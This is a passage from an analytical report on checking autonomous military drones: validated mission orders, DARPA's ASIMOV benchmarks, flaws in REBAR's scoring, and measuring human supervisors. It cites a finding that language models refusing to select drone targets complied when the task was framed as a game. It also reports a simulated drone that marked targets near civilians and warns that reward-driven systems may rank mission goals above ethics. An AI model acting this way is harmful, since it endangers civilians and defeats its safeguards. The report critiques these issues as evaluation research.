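δ: G × R → G ∪ E

An order with n goals has 3n branches, so ten goals give 30. The number of complete routes can grow much faster. If ten goals followed one another whatever the result of each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes. A person can read the 30 branches in a few minutes and leave the routes to a program.

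The third outcome has had several names and meanings. It was called "constraint" in 2017 and "exception" in 2020, and an early version of the ontology used "violate". In the 2017 paper, it could mean that continuing would be unethical, that time had run out, or that the vehicle could not determine whether it had succeeded. In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues used it for a goal that conflicts with an ethical constraint. Anyone who uses mission logs as evidence of restraint needs to know which meaning applies, because a logged exception could mean that the vehicle stopped short of a forbidden act or only that a timer expired.

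### The Sailor Overboard order

The group's four test missions involve a sailor overboard, a lifeboat, a pirate attack and a hospital ship. In the simplest, a sailor falls off a ship and a drone stays nearby until the crew have completed the rescue. Brutzman and colleagues divide the drone's mission into four phases: launch, rendezvous, tracking the sailor until safe, and return. Each phase has three outcomes, which makes 12 branches.

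The order is a text file in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which the group designed for both naval officers and machines to read. AVCL is a form of XML, a standard text format in which a label marks each piece of data. The version by Brutzman (2019), in *SailorOverboard.xml*, adds a search in case the sailor is not at the expected position. It therefore has five goals and 15 branches, which lead to three end states:

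| Goal | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Rendezvous | Halt, deploy beacon | Halt, await orders |
| Rendezvous | Track | Search | Return |
| Search | Track | Return | Return |
| Track until safe | Return | Return | Return |
| Return | Halt for pickup | Halt, deploy beacon | Halt, await orders |

The mission has 29 complete routes, few enough that an officer could talk through them all in an afternoon. We can count them by working backwards from the return, which can end in three ways. Each of the three results of tracking leads to the return, so there are nine routes from tracking onwards. There are 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 from the search, 9 + 15 + 3 = 27 from the rendezvous and 27 + 1 + 1 = 29 from the launch.

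One row of the table looks odd because the drone goes home if it loses sight of the sailor while tracking, just as it would after a successful rescue. This may be acceptable close to a ship with lookouts, where an operator can take manual control, but many officers would want the drone to search again. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes an earlier plan of the mission with a separate entry for losing contact with the sailor, which the later plan omits.

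The time limits raise a similar question. The drone has 300 seconds to launch and 6,000 seconds (an hour and 40 minutes) for each of the other goals. If the time for tracking runs out before a rescue boat arrives, the drone leaves, however it labels the result. Because the order is readable, an officer can object to such choices before launch, which is probably the method's greatest practical benefit.

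The instruction that the drone must not interfere with the rescue appears only in the written description of the tracking goal. The file contains no constraints that software could test, so the order specifies where the drone goes after an exception but not what counts as one. The rendezvous requires a detection probability of 0.5, but the file does not specify whether success means finding the sailor or searching well enough to have an even chance of doing so.

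### Checking the order

Software can check an order against a schema, which lists the labels that AVCL allows and the kind of value each one takes. This check catches a misspelt label, or a word where a number belongs, but not a wrong number. In the Sailor Overboard file, the launch goal has a longitude of 121.506, but a comment beside it gives a position in Monterey. The longitude lacks the minus sign needed for positions west of Greenwich, which puts the goal near China's Shandong Peninsula. Even with the minus sign, the goal would be on dry land, about 35 kilometres east of the position in the comment. The mistake hardly matters in an example file where all the other positions are zeros, but the check would also miss it in a real order.

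To check the logic, a conversion program translates the order into the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO), the group's formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. The translation consists of three-part statements, such as "Rendezvous / next on failure / Search". The MEO adds rules:

- A mission starts with exactly one goal.
- Each result of a goal has at most one next goal.
- No goal can come after itself.
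- A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can achieve every goal and recognise when it is about to break any constraint.

A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the statements and rules together, and analysts can run queries on the result.

If an officer changes the tracking row so that a drone that loses the sailor goes back to searching, the mission contains a loop, because a successful search leads to tracking again. A query for loops will detect this. Loops are prohibited because a drone in one might never come home. The officer could replace the loop with a second search and a second tracking goal, which would add six branches. The officer could also put a time limit on the whole loop, which the group's more recent work allows if the limit ensures that the mission ends.

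An order can also contradict the machine's description. Suppose the officer adds a constraint that the drone must stay at least 200 metres from any rescue helicopter. Under the MEO's rules, the drone must then be able to recognise when it is about to come too close. If it is described as unable to detect other aircraft, the reasoner can report a contradiction before launch. An officer with one drone might notice this unaided, so the software is more useful when there are six types of drone and forty constraints.

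The result is different if the drone's description does not mention aircraft. The MEO uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If somebody has assigned the drone to the mission, and the rules imply that any such drone can recognise every constraint, the reasoner may infer that this one can detect helicopters even if it has no suitable sensor.

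OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If an author mistakenly gives a failure two next steps, "search" and "return", the reasoner may infer that searching and returning are the same goal, unless another statement rules this out. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In 2022 they were exploring a possible remedy, SHACL, a language for testing whether data fits a required pattern.

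The group's published queries are simpler than the helicopter example. They list a mission's branches, find its starting goal and look for loops, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's project website. The group leaves it to future queries to confirm that an order contains the necessary ethical constraints. The school's translation of Sailor Overboard keeps the starting goal, branches, phase names and comments but drops the positions and time limits, so queries on it could not be used to detect that the launch position is on the wrong side of the Pacific.

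Similarly, such a translation would not reveal the conflict in the lifeboat drone's orders, because nobody can work out, without knowing the positions and currents, whether the boat will drift to the border. The three-outcome format does at least give the commander a place to specify where the drone should go after an exception.

Leaving a next step blank in a mission order can be dangerous. Under the default rules in Brutzman and McGhee's lifeboat and pirate diagrams, an exception with no stated next step leads to the order's general exception state or, if there isn't one, to the next step for failure. A failure with no stated next step leads to the same place as success. So if an order states next steps only for success and has no general exception state, a drone that reaches a forbidden border moves on to its next goal as if it had succeeded. The lifeboat order does have a general exception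 state, in which the drone halts and awaits orders. Rejecting any order with a blank next step would be safer still.

### What a valid order leaves open

Brutzman and colleagues claim that the MEO can confirm that no way of carrying out the mission would break the robot's constraints. This strong claim depends on assumptions that they state in the same paper. The conditions for success and failure, and the meaning of each constraint, are outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the robot understands its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint.

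Suppose the drone's camera mistakes an orange buoy for the sailor. The drone then follows its order perfectly, reporting success and tracking the buoy while the sailor drifts away. None of the 15 branches helps, because the drone chooses a branch only after labelling the result. If it labels each result correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all four labels on the direct route are right is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. So even with an order that passes every check, about one mission in thirteen would include a wrong label.

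CNA (2022), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, compiled 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. One of them is whether a system can recognise symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as the Red Cross. The MEO can record that a vehicle has this ability, but someone has to test the vehicle's cameras in realistic conditions to find out whether it does.

A valid order can also contain the wrong constraints. The helicopter limit would pass the check whether it was set at 20 metres or 20 kilometres, although 20 kilometres would keep the drone out of the rescue. The check also doesn't settle conflicts between duties, such as staying with survivors and respecting a border. The 2022 paper assumes that the mission planner has already resolved them. Brutzman and colleagues write that a rival method, answer set programming, can be used to reason about competing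 ethical priorities, but that its greater detail may make it harder for commanders to follow.

Unforeseen events are harder still. Suppose a second sailor jumps in to help the first, and the current separates them. The order has a single target, the "sailor in water", and the drone has to report success, failure or exception. Whichever it reports, the order gives a valid next step. The order can be tested exhaustively only because it reduces everything that could happen at sea to these three labels. Testing all 29 routes covers every sequence of results the drone can report, but not how it decides what to report.

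The group has tested the branching separately from the perception. In a Python program from the Naval Postgraduate School, a person plays the robot. The program prints an instruction, and the person types a letter for success, failure or abort. This is a sensible way to test the branches, but it provides no evidence about sensors.

Such runs can also reveal differences between versions of an order. In a test of Sailor Overboard that the Naval Postgraduate School recorded, the launch succeeds, but the rendezvous and the search fail. The program then tells the drone to halt and await further orders, whereas the AVCL file sends it back to the ship. The two versions may date from different times. But one of the group's principles is that nothing may change the meaning of an order between approval and execution, and a commander who had approved one version would not expect the drone to behave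 as the other directs.

### Simulation and qualification

To address these limits, the group would test the machine as well as the order. In 2020 their guiding claim was that validated orders give commanders confidence in "offboard systems". On the Naval Postgraduate School's website, the claim now covers only "qualified offboard systems". Unmanned systems would have to qualify for their work, as sailors do, and Brutzman and colleagues have designed missions of increasing difficulty for this purpose. They propose to run a vehicle's real hardware and software in a virtual environment and then study the mission logs. Field trials would follow, and both commanders and engineers would have to approve the system.

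The group's simulator, the AUV Workbench, models how water moves a vehicle and lets people rehearse a mission before launch. This can reveal problems that typing in results would not, such as a vehicle that cannot reach the search area in time. It can reveal the mistake with the buoy only if it reproduces what the camera would see realistically enough.

The group also relies on the officer who approves the order and remains accountable for it. In a March 2020 briefing, Brutzman and colleagues suggested that an officer should be able to say that she understands and approves the mission, or that her own team could carry it out. If she cannot, the order is probably ill-defined. This test guards well against obscure orders, but less well against clear orders that leave something out. Sailor Overboard is easy to understand, and a crew could carry it out because they already know to keep clear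 of a rescue boat, but the drone has only the instructions that somebody has put into its order and software.

Brutzman and colleagues also argue that other designs give weaker guarantees. A system that learns by maximising a reward may put a mission goal above ethical behaviour, especially if it has learned the reward itself. With a finite order, the drone can choose only branches that the commander wrote, whatever the reward. This is an advantage, but it applies only to the drone's choices, and a drone that misjudges its own position can still cross the border.

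A validated order therefore gives the commander good reason to expect only that the drone's software will select the step she approved for each result the drone reports. To be confident that the drone will not do what she has forbidden, she also needs evidence that it reports results correctly and can carry out the steps.

### Trials and later work

There is little public evidence of that kind. In Monterey Bay, Aries carried out missions with success and failure branches, but without ethical constraints. By 2020 the group had run Sailor Overboard as an interactive simulation, and Brutzman and colleagues wrote that the full method still needed to be demonstrated on all the missions.

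That December, Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission and detects loops. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3, and the game produced some outlandish responses. The game demonstration was rough, but it suggests one way to test an order against events its author did not think of.

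The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) public list of project events ends in March 2022. It includes plans for certifying systems through field experiments, but no sea trial of an order with ethical constraints. In October 2022, Brutzman (2022) made the order in *SailorOverboard.xml* a template for an NPS course on networked unmanned systems.

A later version (3.1) of the Naval Postgraduate School's ontology adds questions for the people who develop and use autonomous systems. One is whether all parties have identified the important terms that need definitions. Like CNA's questions, these cover matters that goals and branches leave out, but people have to answer them, and a reasoner cannot check whether the answers are true.

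*Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) reports a sea test of a related approach, using new mission software called DINOS-R on Sentry, an underwater vehicle belonging to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. The software combines machine learning and quick reactions with symbolic decision-making, which Thierauf included to make the vehicle's behaviour understandable, repeatable and provable. The trial is evidence that software of this general kind can run on a working deep-sea vehicle. But DINOS-R is a different system from the MEO, so the trial does not show that the NPS checks would keep a drone out of forbidden airspace.

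## Scoring how ethically the machine behaves

The commander knows from a valid mission order which step her drone's software will choose for each result it reports. But she does not know whether the drone will notice a swimmer beside the lifeboat, or what it will do if it does. To find out, testers have to put the drone in such situations, record what it does and turn the record into a score she can use. In 2024 the US military began funding research into such scores under a programme called ASIMOV.

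### The ASIMOV programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US armed forces. It published a call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in January of that year. DARPA wanted benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme is named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories often feature robots that do harm despite their ethical rules. It is separate from the ASIMOV safety questions for robots in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

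The contractors design tests for autonomous weapons and do not build weapons or control software under the programme. DARPA chose these weapons as the test subject because it considers them the hardest case. An opponent may be trying to deceive the machine, and developers have far less training data than the makers of driverless cars do.

The call starts from five principles that the US Defense Department already applies to AI:

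- Responsible: people exercise judgement and care, and answer for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: organisations take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology, and outsiders can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: the system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within them.
- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

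Several of these describe organisations more than machines. For example, a flight log can show whether a drone mistakes one group of people for fighters more often than another, but not whether its developers worked to reduce bias.

DARPA wanted contractors to express the results as Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs), so that a tester could describe a system as "Equitable ARL8", for example. ARLs are modeled on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. The top step of NASA's scale requires a system to have been proven in real operation, according to *RAIL* (2026), a proposal for a readiness scale for AI in general. ASIMOV's levels are not tied to real operation in this way, because contractors work them out mainly in simulation.

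DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all sell weapons, so they are helping to design tests that their own products may have to pass. DARPA requested $5 million for the programme for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA announced the contracts.

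### Three tests of a benchmark

Each contractor's benchmark has to pass tests of its own. The call sets three, with targets for the two year-long phases of the programme:

| Test | Question | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How many scenarios can the benchmark score? | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Does the score survive small changes? | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How few inputs does it need? | None | Not yet set |

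For coverage, DARPA gives the example of evaluators who try 1,000 scenarios. If the benchmark accurately measures 800 of them, coverage is 80%. For repeatability, they might run 50 versions of one scenario with minor differences, such as radar in place of infrared. If 30 versions get the same score, repeatability is 60%.

Compactness is the number of inputs in the full benchmark divided by the number in a shortened one, so cutting 100 inputs to 40 gives 2.5. The shortened version has to keep 90% of the first-phase coverage, so a contractor that only just met the first target could end up with a compact benchmark that covers 72% of scenarios. Shortening could also remove the only check on a rare and terrible failure, because a check that nearly every machine passes hardly ever changes a score and is therefore an obvious one to cut.

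None of the three tests shows that a score predicts conduct in the field. A program that gave every machine level 5, whatever the machine did, would return a score for all 1,000 scenarios and the same score for all 50 variants, and it would need no inputs. DARPA's stricter wording, which requires the benchmark to return the "correct" level, would rule this program out, but then somebody has to know the correct level by other means. DARPA planned for a government team to verify the benchmarks and for outside advisers on ethics, law and society to review how the machines behaved. If these reviewers agreed with a score, that would show that it matches expert opinion of a simulated scene, which is useful but doesn't show how the machine would behave in the field.

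The call comes closest to field testing in its second phase, when the government team may collect real sensor data to calibrate the simulators. Those data can show whether a simulated truck looks like a real one in infrared, but not whether a drone that holds fire in the simulator will also hold fire over a town. There is reason to doubt that it will if a language model makes the decisions, since Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that models which refused to pick out targets in drone images complied once they interpreted the task as a game.

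A direct test would be fairly simple to design, though expensive. Testers could send five machines with different scores on the same tasks at a military range, with dummies as bystanders, and rank the machines by how often they broke their limits. That ranking would match the order of the scores by chance only once in 120 times, so even a small trial could be informative.

The programme was due to last 24 months, ending around the close of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's web page, describes its aims but gives no results. DARPA has published no scores against the three targets and has announced neither a second phase nor an end to the programme. It still requested money for the work for the 2026 budget year. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* lists ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems in that request, and Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology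 Development and Commercialization* (2026) names autonomy readiness levels among the areas where companies might find a partnership. So far, outsiders can examine mostly the contractors' own papers.

### From five principles to 135 observables

The most detailed of these is *REBAR*, a DARPA-funded benchmark published in May 2026 by Jonathan Diller of the University of Pennsylvania and 16 colleagues, several of them at Kitware. It breaks the five principles down into 43 key attributes, such as object detection, then into 121 desirable behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task, and finally into 135 observables. Testers can log each observable during a run and mark it as passed or failed, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

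The links form a network because one attribute can count towards several principles. People also have to decide which principle each item belongs under. Diller and colleagues define the ability to shut down a misbehaving system as part of being governable, but DARPA's call gives it as an example of being reliable. A drone with a faulty off switch could therefore lose marks under different principles in two benchmarks that both follow the Defense Department.

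To set up a test, a user describes the mission and the scene in ordinary language, for instance one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A program based on a large language model converts the description into settings for Falcon, a photorealistic simulator. Other software then creates up to tens of thousands of variations of these settings and checks that no two objects overlap. The drone's actual software flies each version in the simulator, while the test system records where the drone goes, what it detects and what it decides.

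Testers can also replace the drone's camera-based detection with perfect information from the simulator. If the drone still marks a target beside a bystander, the fault lies in its reasoning rather than its detection. DARPA asked for this separation of ethical from technical performance in its call. It is one of the best features of the design, because accident investigators can rarely rerun a real crash with perfect information.

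### What makes a scenario difficult

*REBAR* gives each scenario an ethical difficulty, a rating of how hard it is to act within ethical and legal limits there. The rating depends on the scenario and not on the machine under test. Diller and colleagues illustrate it with a drone that has to recognise vehicles from the air. Four factors affect the task, each with ten steps rated from 10 to 100. Four of the steps are:

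| Factor | Rated 10 | Rated 20 | Rated 50 | Rated 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from solar noon | 0 | 0.89 | 3.56 | 8 |
| Rain level | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Altitude in metres | 500 | 1,100 | 2,900 | 6,000 |

The difficulty d of the whole scenario is the lowest of its ratings:

d = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₖ)

A flight with a rain level of 1 gets a difficulty of 20 if the other three factors are all harder. Oddly, a flight in the thickest fog on the scale but with no rain gets a difficulty of 10, the same as on a clear day, and so does any flight at solar noon, whatever the rain, fog and altitude.

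Diller and colleagues chose the minimum to avoid overstating what a success shows. A drone that finds a truck in thick fog on a dry day has not shown that it could do so in thick fog and heavy rain. If we assume that a machine that copes in some conditions also copes when no factor is harder, a success with fog rated 100 and rain rated 10 covers every scenario with fog up to 100 and rain up to 10. It covers all combinations of fog and rain only up to level 10, the minimum of the two ratings.

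By the same reasoning, failures should be scored at the maximum. A drone that fails with fog at 100 and rain at 10 can be expected to fail wherever both factors are at least that hard. That includes level 100, where fog and rain are both at their worst, but no lower level. The tester should therefore record a pass with these settings as "passed at 10" and a failure as "failed at 100", but REBAR's rule scores both as 10. Unless readers look up the settings, they cannot tell whether a failure at low difficulty means the drone missed a truck in bright sunshine or in dense fog.

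Low difficulty ratings will also be common. If testers set each of the four factors at random to one of its ten steps, 59% of scenarios would have a difficulty of 10 or 20, 13% would reach 50 or more, and one in 10,000 would reach 100. To test a drone at high difficulty, testers must make all four factors hard at once.

Whoever writes the table has considerable influence over the result. Adding a fifth factor can lower a scenario's rating but never raise it, so ratings from two different tables are not comparable. A manufacturer could define the top of the fog scale as light mist, which would make its drone seem to have passed a much harder test. Users can adjust the tables to suit their missions, which is sensible, but a buyer should insist on seeing the table or, better, writing it.

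Rain, fog and altitude mainly measure how hard it is to see. That matters ethically, because a drone may attack a fishing boat that it mistakes for a warship. But the hardest moment for the lifeboat drone, when the survivors drift towards the forbidden border, could come at noon in perfect visibility and would score 10 in this table. Fog at dusk over an empty sea could score far higher, even though nobody is there to be harmed.

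DARPA's call mentions sources of difficulty closer to ethics, such as nearby civilians, a change in the rules of engagement, or an enemy who pretends to surrender to attack. Testers can easily grade the distance to a civilian in ten steps, but it is much less clear how they would grade a conflict between two duties. If they leave the conflict out of the table, they will treat the scenario as if it had none.

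### How a failure can raise the score

A drone passes an observable if its performance x reaches a threshold τ, where both are between 0 and 1. In the vehicle example τ is 0.5, so the drone has to detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it is in view. A detection counts only if the drone's software gives it a confidence above 0.35. A drone that passes earns the difficulty of the scenario, d, as its score. Where performance is easy to grade, it also earns partial credit of up to four points:

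s = d + 4(x − τ)

At a difficulty of 20, a drone that detects the vehicle in 80% of frames scores 20 + 4 × 0.3, or 21.2. A drone that fails gets no score for that observable. (Diller and colleagues also mention partial credit for falling short of the threshold, but do not explain how it fits with this rule.)

Further up the network, each item gets two numbers based on the items directly below it:

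score = lowest score among the items passed

confidence = number of items passed ÷ number of items

Testers then average both numbers over all runs. In *REBAR*'s worked example, one key attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. The first two belong to one behaviour and the third to another. In the first run the drone passes everything, so the first behaviour scores 30 and the second 50. The attribute gets the lower score, 30, at 100% confidence.

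In the second run the drone fails the easiest observable, which has a difficulty of 30. The first behaviour now scores 80, because only the harder observable is left. The attribute scores 50, the lower of 80 and 50, at 67% confidence. Its average over the two runs is 40, at 83% confidence. Two perfect runs would have averaged 30, so failing the easiest observable raised the score by ten points.

Further failures raise it more:

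| Observables passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| 50 and 80 | 50 | 67% |
| 80 only | 80 | 33% |
| None | No score | 0% |

Diller and colleagues acknowledge that the failure in their example produces a higher score with lower confidence. They report two numbers to track successes and failures separately at every level, and so that the confidence gains statistical weight with more runs. This is defensible if people read the score as the difficulty at which the drone succeeded and the confidence as how often it did so. Combining them into one number would hide whether a drone had failed an easy test or a hard one.

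If a navy used the score by itself and required an ARL of at least 40, it would accept the drone that failed and reject the one that passed everything. A manufacturer whose contract depended on that number would have a reason to fail the easy tests, an example of Goodhart's law. One remedy is to take the minimum over every item, passed or failed, so that both runs score 30 and only the confidence reflects the failure. *RAIL* describes an earlier readiness scale in which a system's overall level is its lowest level on any dimension, so a weakness cannot improve the result.

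The worked example also departs from the written formula, which calculates an attribute's confidence by counting the items directly below it. In the second run, both behaviours still have a score because the drone passed at least one observable in each, so the formula would give a confidence of 2 out of 2, or 100%. The example counts observables instead and gets 2 out of 3. Under the written formula, the drone that failed would score 50 at 100% confidence, higher than the perfect drone's 30 at 100%, with no sign of the failure. Software based on the paper would avoid this problem by counting observables.

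"Confidence" is a misleading name for a pass rate, because a few clean runs are enough to reach 100%. The pass rate also weights all failures equally. With 135 observables, a single failure lowers confidence to 99.3%, whether the drone overlooked a parked truck or marked a hospital as a target.

Because partial credit adds so little, the score mostly reflects how hard the testers made the scenario. Nearly all the information about the drone itself is in the pass rate. The commander would learn more from a table of pass rates at each difficulty level, with dangerous failures listed separately, than from any average.

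### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to find and report military assets, such as a mobile radar. The drone flew to an area named in an intelligence report, searched it in parallel strips, and marked targets when certain conditions were met. The team varied the direction of approach, the target's concealment, and the number and proximity of civilians. They did not vary the weather, so in this respect the experiment reflects ethical difficulty more closely than the table with rain and fog does.

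Running 215 configurations produced 12 levels of difficulty. The listed settings allow only 72 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 3), so many configurations must have differed in some other way, unless some of the listed values are the ends of ranges. The published results cover eight of the 12 levels and five of the 43 key attributes.

The drone did well on four of those attributes: detecting objects, classifying civilians and their vehicles, classifying enemy forces, and accomplishing its mission. The fifth was whether it refrained from marking targets near bystanders, and there its confidence was low even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

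This shows why mission success is a poor measure of restraint. The drone recognised bystanders and went ahead anyway, which its high success rate would have hidden. A commander could respond at once by keeping the drone away from towns.

The cause may be simple, however. According to *REBAR*, the drone marks a target when its detector is confident enough, it has seen the object from several angles, and it has given the object the same label in consecutive frames. None of these conditions concerns people nearby. The experiment therefore shows that the benchmark can detect a drone with no evident rule about bystanders. The team tested only one drone, so it is not yet known whether the benchmark can distinguish a careful drone from a slightly less careful one. They plan to test a variety of others.

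The rating "low difficulty" can also mislead. Under the minimum rule, a configuration could get that rating because the target was in plain view, even with a crowd around it. The advice to keep the drone away from civilians holds either way, but an engineer fixing the drone would need to know whether it ignores a lone passer-by or only fails in crowds.

Diller and colleagues describe two main limits. First, building the network of observables, and the software that reads them from the logs, takes a lot of work by people who understand both robots and the military task. They think generative AI might do some of this work, but it is still hard to keep its output tied to the facts of the task. Second, simulation cannot measure some things, such as whether a hardware kill switch works or whether the machine withstands physical tampering. The kill switch is central to being governable, one of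 the five principles, so the simulated score for at least that principle has to be combined with evidence from physical tests.

### A number for the law and a letter for ethics

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, a team that includes two Lockheed Martin researchers, proposes using such evidence in the score itself. The score has three components. The first is the ethical difficulty of the mission. The second is the machine's ethical capability, which comes from records of its design, abilities and testing. The team settles both before any simulation begins. The third is ethical activity, which is how the machine behaves in simulated versions of the mission. A kill-switch test could count towards capability, but so could impressive paperwork for a machine that behaves badly.

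Each of the five principles gets a score with two parts. The first is a whole number for compliance with the law of war. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters can follow for conduct beyond what the law requires. An A stands for "double intention", the principle that an attacker must actively try to reduce harm to civilians and make some sacrifice to do so, instead of merely not intending the harm. A B stands for honour.

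Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an armed drone that finds an enemy convoy in a zone where the drone has permission to attack. A hospital is west of the convoy, an apartment building is north and a taxi is south. If a lawyer judged that an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, the score would be 0, and no letter grade could make up for it. A drone that was legally free to attack but waited until the convoy had passed the hospital might deserve an A.

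The zero is an advantage over *REBAR*, where an unlawful attack could count as one failed observable among 135. Keeping the letters separate from the number also stops a machine from offsetting a breach of the law with good behavior elsewhere. The higher numbers are harder to interpret because Arkin and colleagues do not define what improves by a given percentage. A 20% improvement cannot mean that a machine is 20% more lawful, though it could perhaps mean that it causes 20% less civilian harm than the law would tolerate.

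The Lockheed Martin team also does not give the formula that combines the three components, so nobody else could calculate a score from the paper. The paper is undated, but it cites a meeting held in May 2024, and its contract number suggests the 2025 budget year. It reports no test results. For now, REBAR's formulas have visible flaws but are backed by an experiment, while the Lockheed Martin team has a more sensible way of treating illegality that nobody has publicly tried.

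### Weighing one value against another

Other contractors have published less about their methods. According to Space Daily, CoVar is building a system called GEARS, which represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and derives difficulty ratings from them. Military Embedded Systems reports that GEARS generates its scenes in the Falcon simulator. REBAR also uses Falcon, so if its simulated crowds are unrealistic, both benchmarks may share the error, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

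Saab increases the stress on a system step by step, much as an adaptive exam picks harder questions after correct answers. The company says this also helps systems learn ethically aligned actions. It may well improve their behavior, but it also risks overfitting them to the test scenarios.

At UNSW, the contract supports a project with Arizona State University on measuring the ethical readiness of particular weapons. Three of the university's researchers have also published a method for weighing ethical values against one another, which is necessary in any benchmark with more than one value. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) ask how a simulation should weigh the values when it runs too many scenarios for a person to judge each one. They assume that somebody has already found acceptable measures of the values,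 which is what ASIMOV set out to do. They acknowledge Defense Department funding but do not name the programme.

Their example uses invented data for an autonomous weapon in two kinds of scenario. In scenario 1 it scores 15 for protecting its own side and 4 for proportionality, meaning that civilian harm is not excessive for the military gain. In scenario 2 it scores 8 and 10. The aim is to rank the scenarios by how suitable they are for using the weapon. The researchers calculate the weights in three ways:

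| Weighting method | Weight on protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison between the two values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks higher under two of the methods, but scenario 2 ranks higher under the one that draws on human judgement. Akay and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement is important. But their second method gives a value more weight the further the simulated results depart from the expert's expectations, not the more important the expert considers it. An expert who predicted the pattern for proportionality exactly would reduce its weight to zero.

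With these scores, scenario 1 ranks higher whenever protection has a weight above 6/13, or about 46%. Choosing a weight above or below that threshold means judging how much risk to civilians is acceptable for the sake of one's own troops. If software derives the weight from the spread of its own results, nobody has made that judgement, and the commander who receives the ranking may not realise that someone needed to make it.

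## Measuring whether the human supervisor is in control

Software that ranks scenarios or proposes targets usually leaves the final decision to a person, and the log records that a human approved. That entry shows only that someone was present and pressed a button. She may have studied the image for a minute, or she may have pressed "approve" for the 200th time that day because the first 199 had turned out fine.

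*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how organisations end up with such buttons. They adopt a principle such as human control and turn it into a procedure, which reaches the operator as a dashboard prompt or a threshold to confirm. The operator may remain formally responsible but have no practical way to interrupt or disagree. If something then goes wrong, the person recorded in the approval log had little influence over it. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after analysing several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. The operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

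### Approvals and caught errors

A supervisor can make mostly correct decisions and still miss most of the software's errors. Suppose a drone's software makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and the supervisor rejects two of the wrong ones and approves the other 98. She is right 97% of the time but catches only 40% of the errors. If she had approved every recommendation, she would have been right 95% of the time.

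The same 100 recommendations look like this with other supervisors:

| Supervisor | Decisions correct | Errors caught | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervisor in the example | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Careful supervisor | 93% | 80% | 6% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The careful supervisor stops four of the five errors but also rejects six good recommendations, so her overall accuracy is lower than that of a supervisor who approves everything without looking. Compared with the supervisor in the example, she lets through two fewer errors and rejects six more good recommendations, so she is the better choice if approving an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a good recommendation. That may not be true when the system recommends a search pattern, but it surely is when the system recommends attacking a ship that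 could be a hospital ship.

Testers need both of the last two columns, as the coin example shows. The coin catches more errors than the supervisor in the example, but it rejects good recommendations at the same rate as bad ones. A simple measure of discernment is the share of errors caught minus the share of good recommendations rejected. This measure is zero for the coin and the tape, 40 points for the supervisor in the example and about 74 for the careful supervisor.

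Overall accuracy also rises when the machine improves, even if the human does nothing differently. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a supervisor who approves them all without checking scores 99%.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper in a NATO research series, lists common reasons for involving a person, including performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. The right measure depends on why the person is involved. A supervisor whose job is to stop a rare unlawful attack may never improve the average decision, so average decision quality is the wrong measure of their work.

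### Planting known errors

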